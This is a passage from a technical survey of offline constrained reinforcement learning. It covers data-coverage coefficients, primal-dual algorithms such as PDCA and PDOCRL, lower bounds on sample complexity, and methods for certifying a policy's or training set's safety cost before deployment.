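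Under FISOR's cost limits, FOCAL met the standard on all 26 tasks in its tests. It earned more reward than FISOR in Safety-Gymnasium (0.47 against 0.33) and Bullet (0.54 against 0.39). In MetaDrive, it earned about the same reward but had a higher cost, at 0.70 times the limit against FISOR's 0.25. FOCAL was also faster, taking 1.4 seconds to run a thousand steps of a walking task, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR's diffusion model.

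The most useful result, reported in an appendix, comes from running the trained policies and comparing the critic's assessment of each action with whether a violation followed later in the episode.

| Task | Steps before a violation that the critic judged feasible | Steps judged feasible that a violation followed |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, corridor | 25.7% | 5.6% |
| Car, circle | 12.5% | 3.0% |
| Ant, circle | 22.1% | 10.3% |

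Some of these errors are due to later actions, not the critic, since a careless step can follow a safe one. Still, between an eighth and a quarter of the steps leading to a violation passed the check. The car on the circle had violations in this test, although the main results list its cost as 0.00. Two other tasks had no violations, so the test could not measure missed dangers there.

The critic also depends on examples of failure. In the three speed-limit tasks the researchers examined, fewer than 3% of trajectories had zero cost, so they retrained FOCAL on the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost. The policies still had no violations, but the hopper's reward fell from 0.83 to 0.27 and the ant's from 0.81 to 0.46. With few records near the speed limit, the critic can't learn how close to it the robot may run. The researchers acknowledge that FOCAL gives no guarantee for individual states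 at deployment.

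## 2021–2026: How much the data must cover

All offline methods depend on what the data contain, as FOCAL did near the speed limit. Theorists measure this dependence with the concentrability coefficient. They ask how many records an algorithm needs, for a given coefficient, to guarantee a good policy that stays within its budget.

### A number for coverage

For a policy π with occupancy measure d_π, and a data distribution μ, the coefficient is

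C_π = max over (s, a) of d_π(s, a) / μ(s, a).

Take again the one-step problem with a cautious action (reward 0, cost 0), a bold action (reward 10, cost 20) and a budget of 10. If 80% of the records show the bold action, three policies have these coefficients:

| Policy | Ratio for cautious | Ratio for bold | C_π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 1/0.2 = 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Coin toss | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 2.5 |
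| Always bold | 0 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 1.25 |

The data cover the most dangerous policy best. For a policy that always takes one action, dividing the number of records by C_π gives the number that show that action. C_π is about 5 for the cautious policy, so 1,000 records contain about 200 examples of the cautious action.

The coefficient multiplies a data requirement that is already large. If an action causes a collision with probability either 0.10 or 0.11, a learner needs about 10,000 records of that action to tell which, with a 5% chance of error either way. If the action makes up a fifth of the data, that means 50,000 records in total. Halving the difference to 0.005 quadruples both numbers. No algorithm can avoid this, so the data requirement must grow at least as fast as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error.

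### What the data and the critics must provide

Full coverage means that C_π is bounded for every policy the learner might consider. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives Go as an example where this is unrealistic, since almost every position can be reached by some policy. Data spread evenly over all state-action pairs would technically qualify, but with a million pairs, a policy that spends half its time on one of them would have a coefficient of 500,000. Partial coverage requires a bounded coefficient for only one good policy, usually the best one within budget.

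Besides data, a learner needs a way to generalize from recorded states to others. The mildest requirement is realizability, which means that the class of functions the critic can represent contains the true critic. The 2019 analysis assumed Bellman completeness, which also requires the class to contain the Bellman update of each of its members. A larger neural network makes realizability easier to satisfy but can break completeness, because the class must then contain the updates of the added functions too.

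### Why the price of cost needs more data

Without a cost limit, pessimistic algorithms can manage with partial coverage. The reason lies in how their proofs compare the current policy π_k with the best policy π*. Up to estimation error,

(1 − γ)[ J_r(π*) − J_r(π_k) ] ≤ E_{π*}[ f_k(s, π*) − f_k(s, π_k) ],

where f_k is a suitably pessimistic critic and f(s, π) its average over π's actions in state s. The expectation runs over the states that π* visits, so the data need to cover only π*.

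This no longer holds with a Lagrange multiplier, because updating λ requires an estimate of J_c(π_k), which depends on the states that π_k visits. Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason their method needs full coverage.

For example, suppose a delivery robot can wait at its depot, take the long way or take a shortcut. The budget is 4.

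| Choice | Reward | True cost | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Long way | 5 | 4 | 50% |
| Shortcut | 10 | 30 | 0% |

The long way is the best policy within budget, and its coefficient is only 2. But training starts with λ = 0, where the shortcut is the best policy. To update λ, the learner must estimate the cost of the shortcut, which does not appear in the dataset. If the critic estimates 4 or less, λ stays at zero, the learner chooses the shortcut in every round, and the final policy costs 30. If the critic estimates 50, λ rises, and the learner switches to the long way once λ exceeds 0.11.

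A deliberately high guess therefore solves the example, and it is guaranteed to do no harm under partial coverage, which assumes that the best safe policy is in the data. A high guess is easy to arrange in a table with three rows, but in a large problem the learner needs estimates that are accurate for well-covered policies and high for all others in every round of training. The methods of the next few years differ mainly in how they provide such estimates or avoid needing them.

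### Five attempts

Wu, Zhang, Yang and Wang combined pessimism with a dual update in pessimistic dual value iteration (2021). Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, describe the method's setting as fixed-length episodes whose transition probabilities are a linear mixture. The learner knows the components of the mixture and has to estimate only their weights. The method also allows more general constraints than a limit on expected cost.

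The Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm (PDCA) of Hong, Li and Tewari made no assumption of linearity. It reverses the order of play in the 2019 game. The policy moves first, by a small step that favours actions with a high critic score:

π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) exp(η h_k(s, a)).

The Lagrange multiplier then depends on the estimated cost of the current policy. With a single constraint, it is 0 if that cost is within the budget and the cap B if it isn't. The policy update uses pessimistic critics, but the multiplier update requires a separate evaluator that estimates J_c(π_k) as accurately as possible.

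PDCA replaces Bellman completeness with two conditions: the critic class must contain the true critics of every policy, and a second class must contain the density ratio of the best policy. It also uses a milder coefficient, the root mean square of the density ratio over the data instead of its maximum. If a policy makes a manoeuvre 1% of the time and the data show it 0.01% of the time, the maximum is 100, while the mean square is about 2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within O(ε) of the best reward and of the budget if the number of records is of order

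C² log( I|F||Π||W| / δ ) / ( (1 − γ)⁴ φ² ε² ).

Here I is the number of constraints, and |F|, |Π| and |W| are the sizes of the classes of critics, policies and density ratios. The formula assumes Slater's condition, which requires some policy to keep every cost at least φ/(1 − γ) below its budget. With γ = 0.99, φ = 0.1, ε = 1 and ideal coverage, the formula gives 10^10 records, ignoring constants and the logarithm. The 2019 bound, as Hong and colleagues state it, gives 10^20. If W lacks the best policy's density ratio, PDCA can still match any policy whose ratio is in W, but the number of records required grows as 1/ε⁴.

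In small random problems, PDCA did better than the 2019 algorithm and about as well as COptiDICE. The data came partly from a policy that acted uniformly at random, so coverage was close to full. A neural version of PDCA exceeded the cost limit on four of five tasks from the Bullet simulator, with average costs of 2.3 to 3.5 times the limit. Full coverage was far from certain in these tasks, and a network trained by gradient descent doesn't exactly solve the optimization problem in the theorem.

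Hong and Tewari's 2024 algorithm was a turning point for partial coverage, in a special class of problems. It assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in d known features of a state and action. A finite table is one example, with one feature for every state-action pair. Instead of a full occupancy measure, the algorithm keeps track of the average features that a policy meets, and it considers only weighted averages of recorded features:

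(1/n) Σ c_k φ(s_k, a_k), with each weight c_k between −C* and C*,

where φ(s, a) is the feature vector and C* is a known bound on the best policy's coefficient. The corresponding weighted average of costs is always computable from the data, and the price reacts to that number. The algorithm therefore never has to evaluate a policy that the data do not cover. A critic separately penalizes any mismatch between the weighted features and the current policy.

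The number of records must be of order (C*)² d³ / ((1 − γ)² φ² ε²), up to logarithmic factors. (The power of 1 − γ is lower than PDCA's only because ε here refers to cost per step instead of total discounted cost.) The running time is polynomial. The factor d³ is the weak point, since a grid of 25 cells with four actions has d = 100 when represented as a table, which makes d³ a million.

Two papers from 2024 extended partial coverage beyond linear problems. WSAC, a weighted actor-critic method by Wei, Peng, Ghosh and Liu, multiplies the critics' errors by importance weights. Zhang, Peng, Wei and Liu studied convex problems, where reward and cost can be curved functions of the occupancy measure instead of averages. Ko and colleagues compare both with their own PDOCRL and the earlier methods. They count a method as efficient if it needs only a polynomial number of standard optimization steps.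 The table adds the linear algorithm.

| Method | Data must cover | Function classes must contain | Efficient? | Needs the data distribution or a reference policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 algorithm | Every policy | Every Bellman update | Yes | No |
| PDCA | Every policy | Every policy's critics, best policy's density ratio | No | No |
| Linear algorithm | Best policy | Linear rewards, costs and transitions | Yes | No |
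| WSAC | One policy | Every policy's critics, reference policy's density ratio | No | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues' convex method | Best policy | Best policy's density ratio, an auxiliary function for every ratio | Yes | Yes |
| PDOCRL | Best policy | Every policy's critics, best policy's density ratio | Yes | No |

### PDOCRL and its false solutions

PDOCRL starts from the same linear program as COptiDICE but makes the policy a variable of its own, so it doesn't have to extract a policy from density ratios afterwards. Written for a cost limit, its estimated payoff is

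L = (1 − γ) Q(s₀, π) + (1/n) Σ w(s, a)[ r − λc + γQ(s′, π) − Q(s, a) ] + λ(1 − γ)b,

where the sum runs over the n records. One pair of players chooses the weights w and the policy π to make L high, and the other chooses the critic Q and the price λ to make it low. The weights can't exceed C*.

If Q is the true critic of π for the reward r − λc, the bracket averages zero in every state, and L equals the policy's true Lagrangian (scaled by 1 − γ) whatever the weights are. The opposing players can choose that critic if their class contains it. Apart from sampling error, a policy therefore can't look better than it is, even if the data don't cover it. In the delivery example, with λ capped at 1, the opponents can keep the shortcut's payoff at 10 − 30 + 4 = −16 or lower. The long way is worth 5 for any λ, so the policy player prefers it, and the learner doesn't need to estimate the shortcut's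 cost.

The condition on the critic class is essential. These algorithms look for a saddle point, where neither side can improve by changing only its own choices. Ko and colleagues prove that a saddle point can include a bad policy even if the classes contain the best policy, its occupancy measure and the optimal critics for every value of the Lagrange multiplier.

In their counterexample, γ is 0.5 and a robot starts at a junction. Going left leads to a room with a reward of 1 per step forever. Going right leads to a second junction, where left leads to a room with a reward of 2 per step and right leads to a room with no reward. Both first moves have a value of 1 if the robot continues well, since the better room on the right takes one step longer to reach. A policy that goes right twice gets no reward, but the optimal critic still gives its first move a value of 1, because that value is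 based on a good second move. The best policy's occupancy measure is zero at the second junction, so the weights can't reveal the mistake there. The bad policy therefore gets the same payoff as the best one, and neither side can improve its result.

Adding the bad policy's true critic to the class removes this saddle point, because that critic gives the first move to the right a value of 0 and the opponents would choose it. Ko and colleagues therefore assume that the class contains the true critics of every policy, both for reward alone and for reward combined with each constraint at the largest Lagrange multiplier. Under this assumption and Slater's condition, every saddle point of the exact payoff gives an optimal policy that satisfies the constraints. The assumption is strong, although other actor-critic analyses also make it, and Ko and colleagues leave weaker versions to future work.

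With these assumptions and partial coverage, PDOCRL returns a policy whose reward and cost per step are both within

O( C* (1/φ + 1/(1 − γ)) √( log( I|W||Π||Q| / δ ) / n ) )

of their targets, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of records therefore grows as 1/ε², up to logarithms. For C* = 2, φ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, and with 25 for the logarithm, an error of 0.01 per step requires about 12 billion records, leaving out constants. That error is a tenth of a budget of 10. The formula settles how the requirement grows, but it would rarely justify a particular dataset. As in the 2019 algorithm, the result is a random draw from the policies of all rounds, and the bound applies to the average over draws.

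### What no algorithm can do

Lower bounds show which assumptions are needed. Their proofs construct families of problems that no algorithm can solve without an impractical amount of data. In the table, "no" means that some problems of that kind need more than a polynomial amount of data. All rows but the last come from Che's overview.

| The function class contains | The data provide | Enough? |
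|---|---|---|
| Every policy's critic, linear in known features | Features that vary in every direction | No |
| Every policy's critic | Full coverage, as separate transitions | No |
| Every policy's critic | Full coverage, as whole trajectories | Yes |
| Every Bellman update | Full coverage | Yes |
| Linear rewards and transitions | Partial coverage, as whole trajectories | Yes |
| One policy's critic | Partial coverage, as whole trajectories | No |
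| The optimal critic and every Bellman update | Partial coverage | No |

The first row is a 2021 result by Wang, Foster and Kakade, who proved that the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the horizon. Ordinary regression would succeed under the same conditions, because the features of the records determine every coefficient. Over many steps, however, each round of regression builds on the previous round's estimates. If each round increases the error by half, the error after 20 rounds is about 3,300 times the original.

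PDCA and PDOCRL add an assumption about density ratios because, as the second row shows, full coverage and realizable critics aren't enough without Bellman completeness. The third row matters in practice because many datasets preserve whole trajectories, but most of the constrained theorems assume that records are independent transitions.

The last row is from *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q∗-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026). In its construction, one of two first actions has a slightly higher average reward, by Δ, and leads to a large group of states B. The other leads to an equally large group A. B leads to a final state where a well-recorded action gives a reward of 1. A leads to a final state where one of two unrecorded actions gives a reward of 1, but the data don't indicate which. The optimal value is the same in both groups,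 so the learner can't use even an excellent value function to decide which first action to take.

The data cover the best policy with a coefficient of at most 2. Still, the learner has to either detect the difference Δ in the first reward, which takes about 1/Δ² records, or match states from separate transitions. For example, one record may show that the first action leads to state 512, and another that state 512 belongs to group B. If there are |S| states, a match is unlikely before about √|S| records. With Δ = 0.001 and a trillion states, either method takes about a million records, and the number needed also grows as 1/ε. Since Δ can be arbitrarily small and |S| arbitrarily large, no fixed amount of data is enough for the whole family.

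In *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025) study machines that run indefinitely, where the goal is the long-run average reward. They prove that learning can be impossible if the data covers only the states where the best policy spends its time in the long run. A limited number of records on the states it passes through first is enough to fix this. For example, a patrol robot has to get from its depot to its circuit, and even unlimited data about the circuit won't show it the way. The discounted coefficient partly accounts for these passing states, because the starting state always has an occupancy of at least 1 − γ.

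All these lower bounds concern problems without a cost limit. They also apply to any constrained algorithm that must work for every budget, because a budget so large that no policy can exceed it makes the problem unconstrained. Positive results do not carry over this way, as the difficulty with updating λ shows.

### Near-feasible is not feasible

The guarantees for PDCA, the linear algorithm and PDOCRL are for a near-feasible policy, which may exceed the budget by up to ε. This hardly matters if the budget is a guideline for electricity use, but a legal limit on a dose has no tolerance. In the PDOCRL experiment with the ball in the corridor, the average cost was 0.86 times the budget, but the standard deviation of 0.82 implies that at least one run also went over.

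The obvious remedy is to train with a stricter budget, b − η, so that the true cost stays within b even if the estimate is off by η. In the one-step problem, if the cost estimate is off by at most 1, training with a budget of 9 instead of 10 ensures that the true cost can't exceed 10. It also lowers the share of bold actions from 50% to 45% and the reward from 5 to 4.5.

Slater's condition limits this loss. Suppose some policy has a cost of b − m, and η is at most m. Using that policy instead of the best one in a fraction η/m of episodes brings the expected cost to at most b − η. The reward falls by at most η/m times the difference between the two policies' rewards. Here m = 10, because the cautious action has no cost, and the loss is 1/10 × 5 = 0.5. If m were 2, the same tightening would require replacing the best policy in half of the episodes.

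A higher cap B on the Lagrange multiplier can also reduce constraint violations. Hong and colleagues show that if the two players are within ξ of a saddle point, the cost exceeds the budget by at most ξ/(B − 1/φ). With φ = 0.1, raising the cap from 11 to 40 reduces this bound from ξ to ξ/30, although a higher cap also makes ξ harder to keep small. Hong and Tewari use a cap of 4/φ and tighten each limit by φε per step. For φ = 0.1, ε = 0.03 and γ = 0.99, a budget of 10 becomes 9.7. Both papers prove that, with high probability, the resulting policy satisfies the original constraint exactly and still has nearly optimal reward. The amount of data required stays of the same order.

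Under partial coverage, satisfying the constraint exactly requires one more assumption. Tightening the budget changes the best policy, and the data may not cover the new one. Hong and Tewari instead compare the learned policy with a mixture of the best policies for the original budget and a much stricter one, so the data must cover both.

The method has two practical weaknesses. First, a developer has to choose η, but the error formulas contain unspecified constants and the coefficient C*. If the true error is larger than η, the policy can still go over budget. Second, the theorems require some policy whose cost is below the budget by a margin (Slater's condition), and such a policy may not exist. The papers call this condition mild because one can loosen the budget slightly to create a margin, but loosening gives up part of the protection that tightening is meant to restore. A zero-violation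 constraint, J_c(π) = 0, can't satisfy the condition because no policy has a negative cost, so the guarantees don't extend to the zero-violation constraints that FISOR and MoViL target.

### The coefficient is hard to check

To rely on one of these theorems, a developer needs an upper bound on C*, which the data rarely provide. Suppose 100 records of a one-step problem contain no bold action, and a candidate policy takes that action 10% of the time. The records are consistent with a behaviour policy that never takes the bold action, which would make the coefficient infinite. They are also consistent, at 95% confidence, with one that takes it up to 3% of the time, so the coefficient could be as low as 0.1/0.03, or about 3.3.

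In one-step problems, the coverage coefficient is easy to calculate if the behaviour policy's probabilities are recorded. In longer problems, it also depends on how often the new policy reaches each state, and estimating that is the off-policy evaluation problem again. This is hardest for states missing from the data, where nothing is known about what happens next. C* is harder still to estimate because it is defined for the best policy, which the learner is trying to find.

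Hong and colleagues treat C*, the cap on density ratios, as a tuning parameter in their experiments. A cap that is too high lets a few records dominate the estimates, while one that is too low can exclude every acceptable policy. In the one-step problem, where 20% of the records show the cautious action, a cap of 2 limits a policy's share of cautious actions to 40%. At least 60% must then be bold, so the lowest cost the algorithm can consider is 12, above the budget of 10.

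Zurek and colleagues give an algorithm for long-run average reward that does not need coverage coefficients, which they include among the "unlearnable parameters" that earlier algorithms required as input. It counts how often each state-action pair appears in the data and lowers the pair's value estimate more when the count is small. The algorithm requires a finite table of states, and its guarantee covers reward, not whether cost stays within a limit. The user also can't rely on the error bound to judge how good the policy is, because the bound applies only if the data contain enough records of the best policy's actions, and the user does not know which actions those are.

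## 2022–2026: What can be certified before deployment

The coverage theorems give how much data an algorithm needs in general, but a developer with one dataset and one finished policy wants an upper bound on that policy's constraint cost, with a stated chance of error. Several recent methods provide certificates, but they certify different things.

| Subject of the certificate | Example | Data it needs |
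|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | "The average cost is at most 10" | Other policies' episodes, and a correction for the change of policy |
| One episode's cost | "At most 5% of episodes cost more than 10" | The same |
| A training set | "At most 25% of the selected trajectories are over budget" | Budget labels on a random sample of recorded trajectories |
| A tested policy | "At most 1% of episodes violate the constraint" | Independent episodes in which the policy itself acts |

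The importance-sampling certificates and Seldonian tests of the 2010s belong in the first row. COptiDICE also computes an upper bound on expected cost, but the bound's radius is a tuning parameter, so the bound is not a certificate.

A certificate for one type of constraint doesn't carry over to another. A policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still exceed the budget in some episodes. Conversely, a policy that exceeds the budget in only 5% of episodes can still violate a limit on expected cost, since the expected cost is at least 50 if those episodes cost 1,000 each.

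### A limit on the next episode

Conformal prediction turns past outcomes into a range for the next one. In the simplest case, the policy doesn't change and the developer knows the total costs of 19 recorded episodes. If the next episode comes from the same process, its cost is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It exceeds all the recorded costs with probability at most 1/20, so the largest recorded cost is a valid 95% upper limit for any distribution of costs.

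A new policy breaks this argument because its episodes come from a different process. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, repair it for one-step problems, in which the system observes a situation x, acts and receives an outcome y. Each record gets the weight

w(x, y) = Pr_π(y | x) / Pr_β(y | x),

where β is the behaviour policy. The limit is then the cost at which the records, sorted from cheapest to most expensive, reach the required share of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new case, which the method treats as infinitely expensive.

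In the earlier example, the driver brakes 80% of the time, at a cost of 1, and otherwise incurs a cost of 6. In 100 records, 80 have a cost of 1, so the unweighted 75% limit is 1. But the new policy brakes only half the time, so it would exceed that limit in half its episodes. Weighting the braking records by 0.625 and the others by 2.5 gives each group half the total weight and raises the 75% limit to 6.

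With exact weights, the new outcome falls within a range of level 1 − α with at least that probability. With estimated weights ŵ, the guaranteed probability drops to

1 − α − ½ E_β |ŵ − w|.

If the weights are off by 0.2 on average, a 90% range is guaranteed only 80% coverage. In a synthetic test with 5,000 calibration records and a target of 90%, measured coverage was 90% to 91%. Ignoring the change of policy lowered it to 85% at the largest shift, and sampling outcomes directly from a fitted model gave 87%. On real data about website recommendations, coverage stayed between 89% and 91%.

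*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) extends the method to episodes of many steps. Here x is the starting state and y is the episode's total, so the weight is how often the new policy produces that total divided by how often the old policy does. If 50% of the old policy's episodes and 80% of the new policy's have no cost, each episode without cost has a weight of 1.6. The product of action ratios for one such episode might be a million or zero, but w(x, y) is the average of those products. A developer still has to estimate that average, which is hard for long episodes for the same reason as before. The proof also assumes that the old policy can produce every trajectory that the new policy can.

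The newer method also improves the range by adjusting each end separately. The earlier method widens or narrows the old policy's range by the same amount on both sides. If the old policy's totals lie between 10 and 20 and the new policy's between 25 and 35, a symmetric range that reaches 35 must also reach down to −5. Separate adjustments can give 25 to 35. Only the upper end matters for a cost limit, so a developer can allocate the whole error allowance to it.

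Foffano and colleagues present their range as covering the policy's value, but their weights and proof apply to the total from a single episode. The two can differ greatly. For example, a policy with a cost of 0 in 99 of 100 episodes and 500 in the other has an expected cost of 5, but a 95% upper limit of 0 for a single episode.

The guarantee also averages over situations and over datasets. A 95% limit could hold for every patient in an easy group that makes up 90% of the population but for only half of the remaining patients. A developer has only one dataset, and the true coverage of a 95% limit computed from 99 episodes varies between datasets with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, even when the policy does not change. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) constructs ranges whose coverage holds with high probability for the particular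 dataset used, but only for one-step problems.

### Adding synthetic episodes

Where real episodes are scarce, a developer can train a model of the environment and generate more. This makes an estimate less noisy, but it also imports the model's errors. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, use synthetic episodes and correct for those errors with real ones. Their method for expected performance, DR-PPI, has five steps (written here for cost):

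1. Split the recorded episodes into two halves and train a generative model on one of them.
2. Run the new policy π in the model and average the costs of the synthetic episodes.
3. For each real episode in the other half, compute its importance-weighted cost minus the average cost of synthetic episodes from the same starting state.
4. Add the average of these differences to the result of step 2.
5. Swap the halves, repeat, average the two estimates, and compute a confidence interval from the normal approximation.

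If the model predicts a cost of 6 and the weighted real episodes average 9, the correction is about 3 and the estimate about 9. The model's bias therefore cancels, much as a critic's errors cancel in the doubly robust estimator. But the correction contains the same importance weights as before, with the same noise. In a simulated inventory problem with a true value of −429, the 95% interval was 1,918 wide, against 1,930 for plain importance sampling. The gain was larger in a sepsis simulator (1.19 against 1.58) and negligible for the half-cheetah robot and for hospital records of potassium treatment. Mixing synthetic and real episodes without the correction shrank the inventory interval to 55, but it no longer contained the true value, and the same happened in the other three domains.

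The other method, CP-Gen, gives a range for the policy's value from one particular starting state. It pairs real episodes with synthetic ones from the same start and applies weighted conformal prediction to the differences in their totals. In a continuous problem no two episodes match exactly, so CP-Gen pools starting states within a distance ε_s and differences within ε_r. The guaranteed coverage falls short of the target by an amount of order

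n^(−1/2) ε_s^(−3d/2) ε_r^(−3/2) + ε_s + ε_r,

up to logarithms, where d is the number of state dimensions. With d = 10, halving ε_s multiplies the first term by 2^15, and offsetting that takes about a billion times as many episodes. The theorem also covers the difference within a single pair. The paper adds the resulting band to the average of the synthetic episodes and treats the sum as an interval for the policy's value, but a band that contains 95% of the differences need not contain their mean.

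In repeated trials with a target of 95%, both methods came close:

| Domain | CP-Gen coverage | DR-PPI coverage | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 98% | 96% | 50 |
| Sepsis simulator | 92% | 96% | 50 |
| Half-cheetah | 92% | 96% | 25 |
| Potassium treatment | 94% | 98% | 50 |

With 50 trials, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so these figures can't distinguish 95% from 90%. Mandyam and colleagues also clip the largest importance weights when necessary and leave the resulting bias, which for costs is in the unsafe direction, out of their theory. Even without clipping, DR-PPI's guarantee holds only asymptotically, as the numbers of real and synthetic episodes go to infinity.

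### What bootstrapping a critic leaves out

One way to get an interval with less computation is to resample the recorded episodes with replacement, run FQE on each resample, and report the range of the estimates. This measures how much the estimate depends on which episodes happened to be recorded, but not any error that every resample shares.

In the warehouse example, the dataset contains no fast crossing of the loading bay, so no bootstrap resample contains one either. With a starting guess of zero, every run of FQE estimates the corridor's cost at 1.9, while the true cost is 18.1. The bootstrap interval therefore has zero width. If a neural network replaces the table, the estimates vary a little more, but they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. More data of the same kind doesn't correct the error, and it makes the estimate look more reliable by narrowing the interval around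 the wrong value.

Mandyam and colleagues included a bootstrapped critic among their baselines, and its 95% intervals missed the true value in three of the four domains. On the half-cheetah, the interval was 60 wide and the true value was about 1,990. Bootstrapping is reasonable when a developer has independent grounds to believe that the critic's bias is small, because the bootstrap doesn't measure that bias.

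### Certifying a training set

*Certified Safety Curation*, which Haroon and Fleming published in September 2026, avoids estimating the new policy's cost. It certifies the data on which the policy trains. The method also needs much less information about cost than usual, since nobody has to write a cost function for every transition. Its steps are as follows:

1. A labeller compares pairs of short clips and marks which of the two is safer. From these comparisons, the method trains a function V(s) so that the probability of the first clip being the safer one is σ(ΣV(s) − ΣV(s′)), where σ is the sigmoid and the sums run over the states of the two clips.
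2. Each recorded trajectory gets a score, the average of V over its states.
3. The labeller judges 200 randomly drawn trajectories, with one answer each: over budget or not.
4. A statistical test uses these answers to choose a threshold on the score.
5. Behaviour cloning imitates the trajectories above the threshold.

The test in step 4 checks whether at most a share α of the selected trajectories is over budget. Suppose the selection contains N trajectories, m of them are among the 200 labelled ones, and k of those m are over budget. The p-value is the probability of finding k or fewer over-budget trajectories in m draws without replacement if just over αN of the N trajectories were over budget. This hypergeometric probability is exact for any dataset size. The selection passes if the p-value is at most δ.

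The experiments use α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1. The first threshold keeps the top 15% of scores, so about 30 of the 200 labels fall above it. With a large dataset, the binomial distribution is a good approximation. If 25% of the selection were unsafe, the probability of finding four or fewer unsafe trajectories among 30 would be 0.098, which is below δ, so a selection with four passes. The probability of finding five or fewer would be 0.20, so a selection with five fails. To certify 25%, a developer must therefore observe an unsafe rate of at most about 13%. Selections that meet the 25% limit often fail the test. One with 10% unsafe trajectories passes 82% of the time, and one with 20% passes only 26% of the time.

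After each pass, the method tests the next, larger selection, until one fails or it has tested the top 70%. It then returns the last selection that passed. It can certify a selection that is truly too unsafe only if the first such selection in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ, so repeated testing requires no further correction.

If the first selection fails, the method certifies nothing and returns a conservative selection marked as uncertified. Strict targets make this outcome certain in practice. Certifying α = 0.05 would require about 45 labels above the threshold even if the sample contained no unsafe trajectories, since 0.95^45 is the first power of 0.95 below 0.1, and only about 30 are available. The method never certified that target in the experiments.

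As with Seldonian tests, the share of issued certificates that are false can be much higher than δ. Haroon and Fleming redrew the 200 labels 2,000 times per task for each of three scoring models. On one navigation task, the method certified 65% of the time, and 7% of those certificates were false. On a harder one, it certified 5% of the time, and every certificate was false. The false share is at most δ divided by the certification rate, or about 15% for the first task. A developer can estimate the certification rate from the 200 labels, though the estimate is too optimistic where certificates are rare.

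### Why the method keeps whole trajectories

An alternative is to keep all the data and give safer transitions more weight. In experiments on nine tasks from the shared benchmark, weighting with exact cost information never did better than weighting with the learned V. When the weights used the exact cost of each step, the average cost was 235 for the half-cheetah and 169 for the ant, against a budget of 20.

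A small corridor problem from the paper shows how this can happen. At each of 20 steps the robot chooses a safe or a risky action, and the state records only the step number. A fifth of the trajectories come from an expert who is always safe, and the rest from a policy that is safe 70% of the time at each step, so 76% of the recorded actions in each state are safe. A policy cloned from all the data has a probability of 0.76^20, or 0.4%, of completing 20 steps without a risky action, although 20% of the trajectories contain none. Giving safe actions 20 times the weight raises this probability to 73%, but over 1,000 steps it falls to practically zero. Cloning only the cost-free trajectories gives a policy that is always safe.

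Real states contain more information than a step number, and reweighting succeeded on some tasks. On one navigation task, sharper weights reduced the average cost to 16, below the budget of 25, and earned a higher reward than cloning the selection. On two other tasks, no setting in the same sweep brought the average cost within budget.

### Safe data and unsafe policies

The full procedure kept average cost within budget on 12 of 15 benchmark tasks, with budgets of 20 for the speed-limit tasks and 25 for navigation. Only four of those 12 policies had a certificate, and the other eight were trained on selections that had failed certification. The certificate is stricter than the policy requires, partly because a trajectory with a cost of 26 counts as entirely unsafe when the budget is 25.

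BC-Safe trains only on trajectories within budget, so its training set would pass a test for α = 0, but the policy still exceeded the budget on 3 of the 15 tasks. Its average cost was 37 against a budget of 20 on the swimmer, and 33 and 44 against a budget of 25 on the other two. The curated policy did even worse on the swimmer, with a cost of 59, although only 14.5% of its training trajectories were unsafe. Using the same scores to select more trajectories lowered the cost to 15, so the smaller selection probably left too little data to imitate well.

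Luck can cause the same gap. In the junction example, cloning only the crash-free trajectories still gave a policy that exceeded its budget.

A bound connects the two, but it is too loose to use. If the clone's action probabilities differ from those in the selection by an average of ε in total variation, the clone's expected cost can exceed that of the selection's behaviour policy by up to 2T²c_max ε, where T is the episode length and c_max is the maximum cost per step. For T = 1,000 and c_max = 1, the bound guarantees an excess of at most 1 only if ε is at most 0.0000005.

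The selection is still useful to other learners. When trained on all the data, CDT exceeded the budget by nearly 50% on two of the four certified tasks. When retrained on certified selections, it stayed within budget in all 36 runs, but its reward on those two tasks fell by about three-quarters. With the looser target of α = 0.40, it was safe on only 14 of 24 selections.

All the comparisons and labels in these experiments came from the benchmark's cost function. Simulated errors in the comparisons made the scores worse but didn't invalidate the certificates. The certificates depend on the 200 budget labels, so errors in those labels would invalidate them.

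### Assumptions the records can't confirm

*Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) lists three standard conditions for one-step problems. The recorded outcome must be what the recorded action would produce again in the same case, no unrecorded factor may influence both the action and the outcome, and the behaviour policy must give every action a probability clearly above zero. Problems with many steps and costs add further conditions, and certificates differ in how many of these conditions they require.

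| Assumption | Offline limit on the policy's cost | Training-set certificate | Test of the deployed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known or well-estimated behaviour probabilities | Yes, if it uses weights | No | No |
| Data support every action of the policy | Yes | No | No |
| No unobserved confounding | Yes | No | No |
| Dynamics stay the same | Yes | No | Yes, after the test |
| Complete cost labels | Yes | Yes, on the sample | Yes |

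The training-set certificate needs so little because it makes no claim about the policy.

Small errors in the behaviour probabilities matter because an episode's weight is the product of the ratios at each step. If each ratio is 10% too low, the weight of a 20-step episode is too low by a factor of more than 8. In the inventory problem, the true behaviour policy chose evenly among 11 actions. When Mandyam and colleagues supplied probabilities that were wrong by 0.01, about a tenth of the correct value, coverage fell from 98% to 84% for CP-Gen and from 96% to 90% for DR-PPI.

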